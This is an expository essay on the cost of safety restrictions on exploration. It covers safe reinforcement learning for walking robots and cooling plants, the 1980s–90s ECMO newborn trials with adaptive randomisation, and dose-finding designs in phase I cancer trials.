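Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, tried to stop the same model of robot from falling at all. The learning task was easier because their program adjusted the rhythm and foot placement of a conventional controller that could already walk. A separate recovery policy took over whenever the robot was too high or too low, tilted by more than 15 degrees, or moving sideways or rolling too fast. In the full version of the method, the recovery policy kept control until a rough physics model predicted that the learner would not soon trigger another takeover.

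On the real robot, the program learned an energy-saving walk in 45 minutes and a "catwalk" with its feet close together in 29 minutes, without a single fall. The energy-saving walk used 34% less energy than the standard gait. The robot fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes while learning to balance on two legs, a task the program had first practised in simulation. The abstract gives a total of 115 minutes, but these times add up to 102. The 74 minutes without a fall on the first two tasks are a good record but a short one. If falls came at a constant rate, a robot that fell once every 25 minutes on average would still have about a 5% chance of going that long without falling. Yang and colleagues had also already tuned the takeover thresholds on the real robot using random actions, and the fall counts don't include that tuning.

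Their simulations of the catwalk give an unusually direct measure of what a restriction costs. With the default settings, the robot fell 335 times during training and reached an average reward of 1,575. Yang and colleagues then made the method more cautious in two ways:

| Change to the default | Falls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 335 | 1,575 |
| Predict twice as far ahead before handing back control | 204 | 1,433 |
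| Halve the sideways speed and roll rate that trigger a takeover | 275 | 677 |

The longer prediction prevented more falls and reduced the reward by 9%, while the stricter trigger reduced it by 57%. The figures vary a lot between runs, so the exact fall counts deserve little weight, but the gap in reward is large. A strict trigger interrupts the learner during movements it could have made without falling, and a narrow walk probably needs some of those movements. The real robot couldn't run the prediction fast enough, so its recovery policy kept control for one second at a time instead.

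Nobody measured how much the takeovers slowed learning on the real robot. Yang and colleagues did not run the unrestricted learners there because those learners would have fallen before collecting enough data for a single update. They compared their method with an earlier one, Recovery RL, which uses a trained network to decide when to take over. The robot did not fall under either method during the first round of catwalk training, but Recovery RL's safety policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for theirs. With control for only about a quarter of the steps, Recovery RL's learner would need far longer to learn.

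Takeovers can also corrupt what the program learns. Yang and colleagues' program recorded the learner's proposed action even when the recovery policy had overruled it, so the learner could get credit or blame for the results of the recovery policy's action. They subtracted a penalty for each takeover, which teaches the learner to avoid takeovers but doesn't remove the mismatch. *SafeExplorer* addresses this by adjusting the learner's policy only for steps on which the learner was in control, while still counting the reward from the whole run. On three simulated robots, this led to between 21 and 255 times fewer falls than a standard algorithm, with equal or better final rewards. On one of the robots, 8.7% of takeovers still ended in a fall. On that robot, the corrected method reached the success threshold in all ten runs, and none of the five other methods tested reached it in any. The fall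 counts exclude any falls needed to build the recovery controller.

### Cooling plants with the old controller on standby

Engineers who tried learning programs on a cooling plant could switch back to the working controller it already had. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a test on the server floor of a large data centre, where dozens of units cool the air by blowing it over pipes of cold water. For three hours, the program adjusted every unit's fan and water valve at random every 30 seconds. It kept the settings within a range that past records indicated was safe, and it limited the size of each change because large jumps wear out the hardware.

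From these three hours, the program learned a simple linear model of how the settings affect temperature and air pressure. It then used the model every 30 seconds to choose the cheapest settings that would keep both near their targets. Lazic and colleagues call this model-based reinforcement learning, but some writers would classify it as predictive control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this distinction and does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning.

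To test whether the random changes were necessary, they trained the same kind of model on two other sets of data and let each version run the floor for about a day. The costs below cover power and water, in arbitrary units:

| Data used to train the model | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random changes within the safe range | 110.2 |
| A week of records from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
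| Three hours of best-guess control within the safe range | 140.4 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data but produced a worse controller, because the existing controllers had held conditions so steady that the records showed little about the effects of other settings. The best-guess program always chose the settings that looked best at the time, as in Abbeel and Ng's loop, but it had no demonstrations to start from and performed worst. The three tests took place under different conditions, but best-guess control was also the most expensive at every combination of water temperature and server load that Lazic and colleagues compared. Their result suggests that a few hours of deliberate exploration can be worthwhile where the range of settings is safe. It is consistent with the helicopter theorem, which guarantees only that the learner will match its teacher.

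The best version of the new controller cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9% compared with the existing controllers. That estimate is based on about a day of running the new controller and a week of running the old ones. The old controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran longer tests on two cooling plants, one serving a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their program, BCOOLER, adjusted 12 settings every five minutes, each within a fixed range. In one plant, for example, it could set a chiller's water temperature from 40 to 52°F (about 4 to 11°C) and run one to three cooling towers.

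At each decision, BCOOLER first listed up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 rules about the settings. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 measurements that had to stay within limits, such as the temperature of the water supply. BCOOLER used the spread of the ten predictions to measure their uncertainty. It added this spread to the predicted measurement and discarded any combination for which the sum crossed a limit, so an unfamiliar combination needed a wider safety margin. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it explored by choosing at random, favoring combinations that looked promising but uncertain. It made a decision every five minutes, so it explored about 14 times a day, always choosing from combinations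 that had passed the same safety checks. BCOOLER retrained the networks every day on the new data.

The old rule-based controller ran the system by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or couldn't find any acceptable settings. The researchers and the building-controls company, Trane, could also turn BCOOLER off if its choices made them uncomfortable, and an operator then had to flip the switch again to turn it back on.

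Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers day by day for three months at each site and compared hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It broke the limits on measurements about as often as the old controller. Its savings grew over time, though this may reflect software fixes and cooler weather as well as learning. The savings were smaller on hot days with high demand, when the equipment was already running near its maximum and BCOOLER had few choices.

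The engineers had set the safety rules in advance, and some turned out to be too strict. Sometimes the rules contradicted each other and left no permitted settings. At other times they prohibited settings that the old controller used and that BCOOLER would otherwise have chosen. The building managers had never had to write their requirements as exact inequalities, so some of the rules were stricter than their own practice. The researchers and Trane relaxed them one by one. This shows that the restrictions reduced BCOOLER's performance, but Luo and colleagues could not measure by how much. They would have had to run a less restricted version alongside the first for long enough that both faced similar weather, and three months was too short.

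The BCOOLER team had the same difficulty with old records as Lazic and colleagues. The rule-based controller had kept many settings constant. A network trained on its records could predict energy use quite well from the weather and demand alone, so it learned to ignore the settings, which were the only thing it was supposed to choose. Part of the solution was to train only on data that BCOOLER had generated, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

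### Correcting each action

BCOOLER could discard unsafe settings because it chose from a list. A robot arm or a valve can take any value in a range, and many learning algorithms output one value directly. For this case, Dalal and colleagues designed the minimal correction mentioned earlier, which they call a *safety layer*. It relies on a linear prediction:

next reading ≈ c + g · a

Here c is the current reading, such as a temperature, and a is the list of settings. The list g gives the effect of each setting on the reading, and a neural network estimates it from the current state. If the policy proposes settings a₀ that would take the reading above its limit C, the layer replaces them with

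a = a₀ − λg, where λ = (c + g · a₀ − C) / (g · g)

Suppose a room is at 24°C with a limit of 25°C, and the policy proposes a value of 1 for each of two settings. The first raises the temperature by 2 degrees per unit and the second by 1 degree, so the predicted temperature is 27°C. λ is 2/5, and the corrected settings are 0.2 and 0.6, which lower the prediction to 25°C. The layer cuts the first setting more because each unit of it heats the room more.

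Dalal and colleagues tested the layer only in simulation, on tasks that required keeping an object inside a bounded region. With the layer, the program never broke a limit during training and learned faster than without it. A violation ended the episode, so avoiding violations also gave the program longer runs to learn from.

The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions they first ran for each task to estimate g, which could end in a violation. On a real plant, they would use existing records instead. But g could not be estimated from the cooling records, because the old controllers had hardly varied the settings. A plant would probably need a period of careful random changes first, like the three hours Lazic and colleagues used. The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time, which is reasonable when the limit is the nearest wall but doubtful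 for a plant with 24 interacting limits.

### A safe policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) later combined these ideas. Like the method of Vignola and colleagues, its program, SOOPER, starts from a policy already known to be safe, called the *prior*. SOOPER tries to improve on the prior while the real machine runs and falls back on it when necessary.

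Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes that action and then follows the prior. If the sum is below the limit d, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, the prior chooses the action. For example, ignoring the discount on later costs, suppose d is 5 and the cost so far is 3. An action with a pessimistic estimate of 2.5 would bring the total to 5.5, so the prior chooses instead. As SOOPER collects data, its model becomes less uncertain and the estimate may fall to 1.5, which would lower the total to 4.5 and allow the same action.

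SOOPER plans its policy in a learned model of the machine. A run in the model ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the program receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from that point. Avoiding a takeover therefore increases the program's reward only when it can do better than the prior. The program also receives a bonus for actions whose effects are uncertain, so, unlike ActSafe, it widens the safe set while working on the task.

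Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that the average shortfall in reward per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a model whose uncertainty estimates are correct. It also requires a prior that is at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state the machine might reach, which would be hard to check on a new machine.

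Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior came from a simulator, and the car then learned on the track, making 60 decisions a second. Over five training runs, it ended with about twice the prior's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. Like Vignola and colleagues' model car, it was a small machine on a short course. The results give cost per episode rather than collisions, so they are hard to compare with the fall counts for walking robots. In simulations where three other learning methods started from the same priors, only SOOPER stayed within the limit on every task.

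## The 1985 newborn life-support trial that shifted patients to the winner

In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan planned a trial in which failure meant the death of a newborn. They already believed that one of the two treatments was much better, so they chose a rule that made each new infant more likely to get whichever treatment was succeeding. Only one infant got the treatment they expected to do worse. This left doubts about the result that helped prompt two more trials, in which another 102 infants got that treatment and 58 of them died.

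The main illness was *persistent pulmonary hypertension of the newborn*, in which blood pressure in the lungs stays high after birth, so too little blood flows through them and the body runs short of oxygen. Many of these babies are otherwise healthy and do well if they survive the first days. Conventional care combined a ventilator, which pushed oxygen into the lungs, with drugs to widen the blood vessels there. The pressure from the ventilator could injure the lungs.

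*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (ECMO) does the lungs' work outside the body. A tube drains blood from a large vein, a pump moves it past a membrane where it takes up oxygen, and a heater warms it before it returns to the baby. This can let the lungs rest for several days. The treatment is invasive, and the baby needs heparin, which raises the risk of bleeding in the brain.

Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) report in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* that 28 of 40 dying newborns who weighed over 2 kg had survived when treated earlier with ECMO, which oxygenates blood outside the body. There was no comparison group, but they expected at least 80% of such infants to die under conventional care. An earlier trial in adults had found no benefit, however, and many paediatricians wanted randomised evidence. Bartlett's team in Michigan felt obliged to run a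 trial but was "reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from alternate patients".

### The urn, draw by draw

The original *play-the-winner rule* gives the next patient the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces this rule to work by Robbins in 1952 and Zelen in 1969. Its weakness is that doctors always know which treatment comes next, which could influence whom they enrol. In 1978, Wei and Durham added chance to the rule using an imaginary urn.

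The Michigan urn started with one ECMO ball and one conventional ball. For each infant, the statisticians drew a ball to choose the treatment, then put the ball back. They added a ball for the same treatment if the infant survived, or for the other treatment if the infant died. Once they had added ten balls for one treatment, they would stop drawing and every later infant would get that treatment.

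| Infant | ECMO balls : conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% | ECMO, survived |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 67% | Conventional care, died |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 75% | ECMO, survived |
| 4 | 4 : 1 | 80% | ECMO, survived |
| 5 to 9 | 5 : 1 rising to 9 : 1 | 83% to 90% | ECMO, all survived |
| 10 | 10 : 1 | 91% | ECMO, survived |
| 11 and 12 | No draw | 100% | ECMO, both survived |

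The second infant's death made later infants much more likely to get ECMO. If that infant had survived, the urn would have held two balls of each kind, and the third infant would have had an even chance of either treatment. The chance that the next eight infants would all get ECMO, assuming each survived, would have been about 5%. The death raised it to 27%.

*Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) attributes the trial's failure to the high variability of this rule, since chance in the first few draws can greatly change how patients are split between treatments. Bartlett and colleagues later wished they had started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs and the same first two results, the chance of eight ECMO draws in a row would have been only 8%.

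The urn resembled a bandit algorithm because each result changed the odds for the next patient, but it was not modern reinforcement learning. It ignored how ill each infant was and did not estimate either treatment's survival rate. Statisticians worked out the odds and sent the doctors sealed envelopes. Thompson sampling, starting with no preference between the treatments, would have favored ECMO even more strongly. It would have given the third infant an 83% chance of ECMO, rising to 98% after ten infants, compared with 92% for the urn.

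### Whether one conventional patient was enough

Bartlett and colleagues wrote that their study "proves" that ECMO improves survival, by which they meant leaving hospital alive. Three of the eleven ECMO infants died later, one at 18 months after a brain haemorrhage during treatment had caused severe damage.

Many statisticians found the evidence too weak. Eleven infants received ECMO and one received conventional care. If the treatments were equally good and one of the twelve infants was going to die on either, there would be a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that this infant was the one given conventional care. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reports that an exact calculation by Wei, which allowed for the changing odds of assignment, gave about 5%. The infant who died on conventional care was also the sickest in the trial. Ware and a colleague, Epstein, also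 objected that the design always named a winner, so it would pick ECMO half the time if the treatments were equally good.

The Michigan team's best argument compared survival with ECMO to the earlier survival rate, without relying on the trial's one conventional patient. After the trial, eight more infants at the hospital got ECMO and survived, which made 19 survivors in a row. The method used to bound risk after a run of trials without failures puts the survival rate with ECMO above 78.5%, with 99% confidence. If only 10% or 20% of such infants had survived before, ECMO was clearly better. But the team hadn't published the records behind that earlier rate, and another hospital had just reported that all 15 of its infants with the same illness survived on a modified form of ventilation.

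The statistician Donald Berry (1989), in *Comment*, thought the evidence was already sufficient. He replied that the 50% error rate averages over results that might have occurred but did not, so it is little help in interpreting the trial's actual results. He also argued that researchers should use data on earlier patients, adjusting for how ill they were, rather than discard it because those patients had not been randomised.

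*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* shows how much depends on those earlier patients. It derives an optimal stopping rule for a trial like Michigan's, starting from the belief that about 20% of infants survive with conventional care. If the true survival rates are 80% with ECMO and 20% without, the trial stops after a median of two patients per arm and declares ECMO superior 83% of the time. The rule can stop after so few conventionally treated patients because it relies on the 20% figure, so someone who doubts that figure needs a proper comparison group.

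Some general evidence supported the doubters. Worrall (2008), in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, cites a 1977 review of new treatments in surgery and anaesthesia, which found that only 49% proved better than standard care in randomised trials. The inventors had usually expected their treatments to be better.

### The Harvard trial

Ware and medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals decided that the Michigan data did not justify routine use of ECMO. Their own records showed that 11 of 13 infants with the severe form of the illness had died under conventional care in 1982 and 1983. Ware wanted a fair comparison but also a limit on the number of deaths it could cause. The 1986 trial therefore randomised infants equally between the two treatments, in blocks of four, until four had died on one treatment. After that, every infant would get the other treatment.

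When the fourth infant on conventional care died, the trial had treated ten infants conventionally and nine with ECMO, and none of the ECMO infants had died. The next 20 infants all got ECMO, and 19 survived. If the treatments had been equally good, all four deaths in the first stage would have fallen in the conventional group 5.4% of the time, just over the usual 5% threshold. A standard trial with ten infants in each group would have been about the same size as this first stage. Ware had rejected that design because it might have let eight or more infants die on conventional care.

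Six of the ten conventional patients in the Harvard trial survived, far more than the records had suggested. Ware acknowledged that the researchers had searched the records for a subgroup with high mortality, which would make conventional care look worse than it was. Berry answered that the Michigan infants had generally been sicker than the Harvard ones. That 60% survival rate is still below the 78.5% floor from Michigan, so Berry's conclusion that ECMO was better holds up well, but the Harvard records seem to have overstated its advantage.

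Berry thought the Harvard trial should never have taken place, because its investigators already expected more infants to die on conventional care. He also criticised the four-death rule, which could stop a trial on almost no evidence. If four of six conventional patients and three of four ECMO patients had died, the rule would have switched everyone to ECMO even though its survival rate was lower.

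Berry's other objection concerned consent. In both American trials, doctors asked parents for consent only after the draw, and only if their baby had drawn ECMO. This spared the other parents a frightening decision about surgery that their baby might not get, but at Harvard those parents never learned that ECMO was an option. Berry called this unethical, and Truog reports in *Ethical Conflicts in Randomized Controlled Trials* that the federal office overseeing research on people reprimanded the hospital. In *Zelen randomization*, researchers put this consent procedure to 44 parents whose babies had been in a neonatal trial with ordinary consent, and about half accepted it.

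### The British trial

The Harvard trial did not settle the matter either. Worrall quotes the statistician Stuart Pocock, who argued in 1993 that 19 randomised patients were not strong evidence and gave little basis for using the treatment universally. British researchers called the earlier trials inconclusive because their adaptive designs might have introduced bias. If care improves during a trial, or later patients are less ill, a rule that sends most later patients to the leading treatment will make that treatment look better than it is. At Harvard this problem affected only the last 20 infants, who had no comparison group treated at the same time.

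The *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) enrolled 185 infants from 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995. Half went to a specialist centre for possible ECMO, and half stayed where they were for conventional care. An independent committee monitoring the results advised stopping early because ECMO had a clear advantage.

| Trial | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional care |
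|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Harvard, randomised phase | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Harvard, ECMO-only phase | 1 of 20 | None treated |
| Britain | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

The British figures count every infant sent for ECMO, including the 16% who never received it. The trial also took infants with a wider range of conditions, including 35 with a hole in the diaphragm. Only five of those 35 left hospital alive, all from the ECMO group, according to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (Elbourne, Field and Mugford, 2002). When Elbourne and colleagues pooled the three trials with a small fourth one from Syracuse, ECMO cut the risk of death by 56%. At four years, the British children sent for ECMO were still less likely to have died or become disabled.

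If the conventional group in the British trial had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more infants would have lived. By 1988, a registry of 715 newborns treated with ECMO already showed 81% survival, and Truog asks whether the trial sacrificed infants unnecessarily. But the registry had no comparison group, and doctors had disagreed for years about what it proved. Consent was also a problem in this trial. Doctors sought it before randomizing, but *Making sense of randomization* reports from interviews that parents often understood the trial poorly.

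### What too little exploration cost

The Michigan doctors restricted exploration in advance to avoid deaths they expected. This worked as they intended for the infants in their trial, but it left them without a result that other doctors would accept. If four of the twelve infants had received conventional care and died, and the other eight had survived on ECMO, the chance of such a split between equally good treatments would have been 1 in 495 instead of 1 in 12. That stronger evidence would have meant three more deaths, if the Michigan team was right about conventional care.

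No one can say how many later deaths this would have prevented. The British researchers also wanted to test a referral service and a wider group of infants, so they might have run their trial anyway. But two of them, Macrae and Field, write in *Our study 20 years on* (2016) that the poor quality of the two American trials held back the spread of ECMO. Infants outside any trial may therefore have missed a treatment that would have saved them.

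Robertson and colleagues say the method was rarely used in clinical trials over the next 20 years largely because of the ECMO controversy. One exception, a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the same urn rule but began with a period that guaranteed enough patients in the comparison group. Later trials in cancer and pneumonia used methods closer to Thompson sampling.

Statisticians still disagree about response-adaptive randomisation. Thall and colleagues simulated trials of up to 200 patients and found that, in some cases, Thompson sampling had a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. Robertson and colleagues reply that such results depend on the randomisation rule, and that critics often generalise from one rule to all of them.

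Pawel and Held (2025), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, suggest a compromise. Ordinary Thompson sampling assumes that one treatment must be better. Their version also allows for the possibility that the two are equally good:

chance of the new treatment = P(new is better) + ½ × P(no difference)

The odds of assigning a patient to either treatment stay closer to even while "no difference" remains plausible. In their simulations, rules that moved patients more aggressively usually gave those patients better results but made the final estimates less reliable. They also reanalysed the Michigan data after twelve infants. Assuming one treatment had to be better, the probability that it was ECMO was 99%. With a 50% prior chance of no difference, it was 86%. They conclude that stopping the trial made sense only for someone who had initially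 thought "no difference" was unlikely.

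## Dose-finding in cancer trials: the continual reassessment method and its restrictions

The Michigan doctors kept all but one infant away from the treatment they expected to do worse. Researchers testing a new cancer drug can't do the same, because they don't know beforehand which doses are too high. *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* (2008) points out that phase I studies often have to give some patients unsafe doses to find the highest tolerable one. The choice of method determines how many patients get unsafe doses and how many get too little of the drug to help them.

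The volunteers are usually people whose cancer has progressed despite standard treatment. For each one, the researchers record whether a *dose-limiting toxicity* occurred, meaning a side effect severe enough to stop the dose from rising. They decide which side effects qualify before each trial and usually count only those in the first cycle of treatment.

The trial's main aim is to find the *maximum tolerated dose*. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009) list three definitions in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*. In American trials it is the highest dose at which no more than 33% of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity. In Europe and Japan it is the lowest dose at which at least 33% do, so researchers there recommend the next dose down for phase II. In trials that use a statistical model, it is the dose at which the chance of such a toxicity equals a chosen target, typically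 between 20% and 33%.

The target of one severe side effect in every four patients comes from chemotherapy, where researchers assumed that a higher dose does more damage to both the tumour and the patient. On that assumption, the highest tolerable dose is also the most effective.

### The 3+3 rule

Most phase I cancer trials have used a rule called 3+3. The researchers fix a list of doses in advance, starting with one that animal tests suggest is safe. The steps between doses traditionally shrink as the dose rises, so a trial might start at 10 mg and go on to 20, 33, 50 and 70 mg. Garrett-Mayer (2005), in *Understanding the Continual Reassessment Method for Dose Finding Studies*, sets out the procedure:

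1. Treat three patients at the lowest dose and wait for the results.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, move up to the next dose.
3. If one of them does, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up if none of the new patients has one.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have one, go back to the dose below. Treat three more patients there if only three have had it so far.
5. Stop at the highest dose at which no more than one of six patients had a dose-limiting toxicity.

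The rule is easy to follow, but three to six patients say little about a dose. Suppose the true risk at some dose is exactly 25%. The chance of moving up from it is the chance of no toxicities in three patients, plus the chance of one in the first three and none in the next three:

0.75³ + (3 × 0.25 × 0.75²) × 0.75³ ≈ 0.60

The rule rejects a dose with a 25% risk about 40% of the time and accepts one with a 40% risk about 31% of the time. Because the trial has to pass every lower dose first, it has several chances to stop too early. Garrett-Mayer notes that many users believe the rule finds the dose with a risk of about 33%, but that the true risk at the chosen dose tends to be lower.

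Dose escalation can also take a long time. Le Tourneau and colleagues looked at the first human trials of cancer drugs that American regulators later approved. Of the 21 trials that used 3+3, more than half tested six or more doses. The trial of imatinib, a leukaemia drug, tested 14 doses in 83 patients. Many patients in such trials get doses that are probably too low to work, and few get the dose that researchers eventually recommend.

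*Accelerated titration* designs speed up dose escalation by treating one patient at each dose, raising the dose by 40% or 100% each time, and switching to 3+3 after the first dose-limiting toxicity or the second moderate one. They can also allow a patient to move to a higher dose during treatment. In the first trial of the drug ixabepilone, every patient received the dose that the researchers later recommended. However, these designs make it hard to tell whether a late side effect comes from the current dose or from the cumulative effect of earlier ones.

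### A curve that changes after every patient

The 3+3 rule uses only the results at the current dose. In *Continual reassessment method* (1990), the statisticians O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed using all the results so far. Their method starts with a *dose-toxicity curve*, a guess at the risk of a dose-limiting toxicity at each dose. After each patient, the trial's statisticians update the curve, and the next patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. O'Quigley and colleagues presented this as both an ethical and a statistical improvement, because each patient gets the dose that looks best on all the available evidence.

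In this invented example, a drug has five doses and the target risk is 25%. The researchers guess that the risks are 0.05, 0.12, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55. To allow for being wrong, they raise each number to the same unknown power. A power of 1 leaves the guesses as they are, a power of 0.5 means the drug is more toxic than expected, and a power of 2 means it is less toxic. They start by giving each of these three powers a probability of one third.

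| Power | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 35% | 50% | 63% | 74% |
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1% | 6% | 16% | 30% |

The estimated risk at a dose is the average of its column, weighted by the probability of each power. At dose 3 the estimate is 0.27, which is closer to the target than the estimate at any other dose, so the first patient gets dose 3.

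Suppose this patient has a dose-limiting toxicity. That result had a chance of 50% under the first curve, 25% under the second and 6.25% under the third. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these chances, and rescaling so that they add up to one, gives the three curves new probabilities of 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077. The estimated risk at dose 2 is now

0.615 × 0.346 + 0.308 × 0.12 + 0.077 × 0.014 = 0.251

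The estimate at dose 3 has risen to 0.39, so the next patient gets dose 2.

Suppose instead that the first patient has no such toxicity. The estimated risk at dose 3 falls to 0.23, which is still the closest to 0.25, so the second patient also gets dose 3. If that patient has no toxicity either, the probabilities become 0.15, 0.33 and 0.52, and the estimated risk is 0.1895 at dose 3 and 0.3096 at dose 4. Dose 4 is closer to 0.25 by less than a thousandth, so the third patient gets it. If that patient has a toxicity, the fourth gets dose 3.

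Under 3+3, a trial would have to treat at least six patients before giving anyone dose 3, and at least nine before giving anyone dose 4. The continual reassessment method is faster because one curve links all the doses, so a result at dose 3 changes the estimates for the other four. For the same reason, it doesn't need deliberate exploration. Each patient gets the dose that currently looks best, as under the greedy rule for bandits, but the results still provide information about untried doses.

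The accuracy of that information depends on the curve. O'Quigley and colleagues argued that the curve has to be roughly right only near the target, since the method soon concentrates patients there. At the start, however, the method depends heavily on the guess. Two patients without a toxicity are weak evidence that dose 3 is safe, because by the formula used earlier for clean records, that result is consistent with a true risk as high as 78%.

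### Objections and restrictions

Garrett-Mayer describes worries that the original method might raise the dose in large jumps and that it might start too high, because researchers choose the first patient's dose from a very uncertain guess. Garrett-Mayer thinks the worry about jumps has some merit but finds the other unreasonable, since other phase I designs choose their starting dose in much the same way. That reply doesn't fit the example above very well, because a 3+3 trial of the same drug would start at dose 1, where even the most pessimistic curve puts the risk at 22%, compared with 50% at dose 3.

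Korn, Midthune and colleagues (1994), in *A comparison of two phase I trial designs*, added evidence for the objections. They found that, with each design used as it would be in practice, the continual reassessment method would treat more patients at very high doses and take longer to finish than the standard design.

Statisticians responded by restricting the method. Faries proposed practical modifications in 1994, and Goodman, Zahurak and Piantadosi published a widely used version in 1995. In their version, the trial starts at the lowest dose and treats one to three patients at a time. The dose may rise by only one level at each step but may fall by several. The trial proceeds like an ordinary dose-escalation trial until the first dose-limiting toxicity, after which investigators use the curve to choose doses. Garrett-Mayer traces these changes to the two worries about safety rather than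 to an accident in a trial.

In the example, how quickly the trial reaches higher doses depends mostly on the size of the groups. Suppose the trial starts at dose 1, may not skip a dose and treats one patient at a time. If nobody has a dose-limiting toxicity, the third patient gets dose 3. With groups of three, the seventh patient is the first to get it, as under 3+3. The restricted method has an advantage only after a toxicity occurs, when it can use all the earlier results to decide how far to lower the dose and when to raise it again.

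In *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) proposed a different method, *escalation with overdose control*, which raises the dose as fast as possible while keeping the predicted proportion of patients who get an overdose below a chosen limit. An overdose here is any dose above the maximum tolerated dose, whether or not it harms the patient. In the terms of the opening section, this limit is a safety constraint on the chance of choosing a bad action.

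Suppose the limit is 25% and the three curves are the same as before. Before anyone is treated, doses 2 and 3 each have a one-in-three chance of being an overdose, because their risks are above the target under the most pessimistic curve. The trial therefore has to start at dose 1. After two patients without a toxicity there, the chance that dose 3 is an overdose drops to 24%, and the third patient can get it. Dose 4 takes much longer to reach, because its risk is above the target under two of the three curves. If nobody has a toxicity, the eighth patient is the first to get dose 4, compared with the third under the original method.

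The difference comes from how the two methods treat uncertainty. The original method uses the average estimate and treats a slightly high dose as no worse than a slightly low one. With overdose control, a dose is not given until the evidence makes an overdose unlikely, even if its average risk already looks acceptable.

### What the restrictions cost in simulation

Early simulations disagreed about how much safer dosing hinders learning. Møller, who also published modifications in 1995, compared the original method with two restricted versions. According to Garrett-Mayer's account, the original treated too many patients at high doses, while the version limited to climbing one dose at a time needed many more patients. All three gave unbiased estimates of the maximum tolerated dose. In simulations by Babb and colleagues, overdose control overdosed fewer patients and caused fewer toxicities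 than a version of the continual reassessment method, with comparable accuracy.

The most detailed comparison is by Iasonos, Wilton and colleagues (2008), in *A comprehensive comparison of the continual reassessment method to the standard 3+3*. They simulated 1,000 trials in each of eight situations, with five or eight doses and a target of 25%. They first found that a ban on skipping doses did not make the original method perform worse. They then applied the ban to their main version, which still started at the dose the researchers guessed was best. Møller's restricted version may have been slower because it started low and had more doses to climb through.

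The table compares this version with the 3+3 design and with a version that starts at the lowest dose and treats patients in groups of three. All three situations have eight doses. The numbers of patients and toxicities are medians.

| True best dose | Method | Patients | Trials that found it | Patients treated at it | Toxicities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Curve, guessed start | 20 | 61% | 46% | 4 |
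| | Curve, low start, groups of three | 27 | 65% | 13% | 2 |
| | 3+3 | 27 | 32% | 11% | 3 |
| Fourth | Curve, guessed start | 20 | 43% | 31% | 6 |
| | Curve, low start, groups of three | 21 | 47% | 22% | 3 |
| | 3+3 | 18 | 26% | 22% | 3 |
| Second | Curve, guessed start | 20 | 48% | 36% | 6 |
| | Curve, low start, groups of three | 18 | 48% | 36% | 5 |
| | 3+3 | 12 | 41% | 35% | 3 |

Starting at a low dose and treating patients in groups of three did not make the trials less accurate, and in the first two situations it halved the number of toxicities. The main harm was to patients who got too little of the drug. When the highest dose was the right one, about nine of 20 patients received it in the version with the guessed starting dose, compared with three or four of 27 in the more cautious version. That is a real loss for people with advanced cancer, who may not have time for another treatment,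 although a count of side effects would not show it.

The last situation is the one critics of the original method feared, in which a drug is much more toxic than expected. The 3+3 rule does fairly well in this case. The researchers had guessed that the fourth dose carried a 25% risk, so the trial started there, but the true risk was 50%. The curve methods caused five or six toxicities, compared with three under 3+3, and found the right dose only slightly more often. Starting low did not help much, because the trial still climbed past the second dose before coming back down.

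Restrictions can also change how long a trial takes, sometimes shortening it. Iasonos and colleagues assumed that researchers must observe each patient for 21 days. If the method updates after every patient, the next patient must wait for the previous one's result, while three patients in a group can start treatment without waiting for one another. When two or three patients joined each month, the one-at-a-time versions took about five months longer than the versions with groups. The gap narrowed when patients arrived less often, because fewer of them had to wait.

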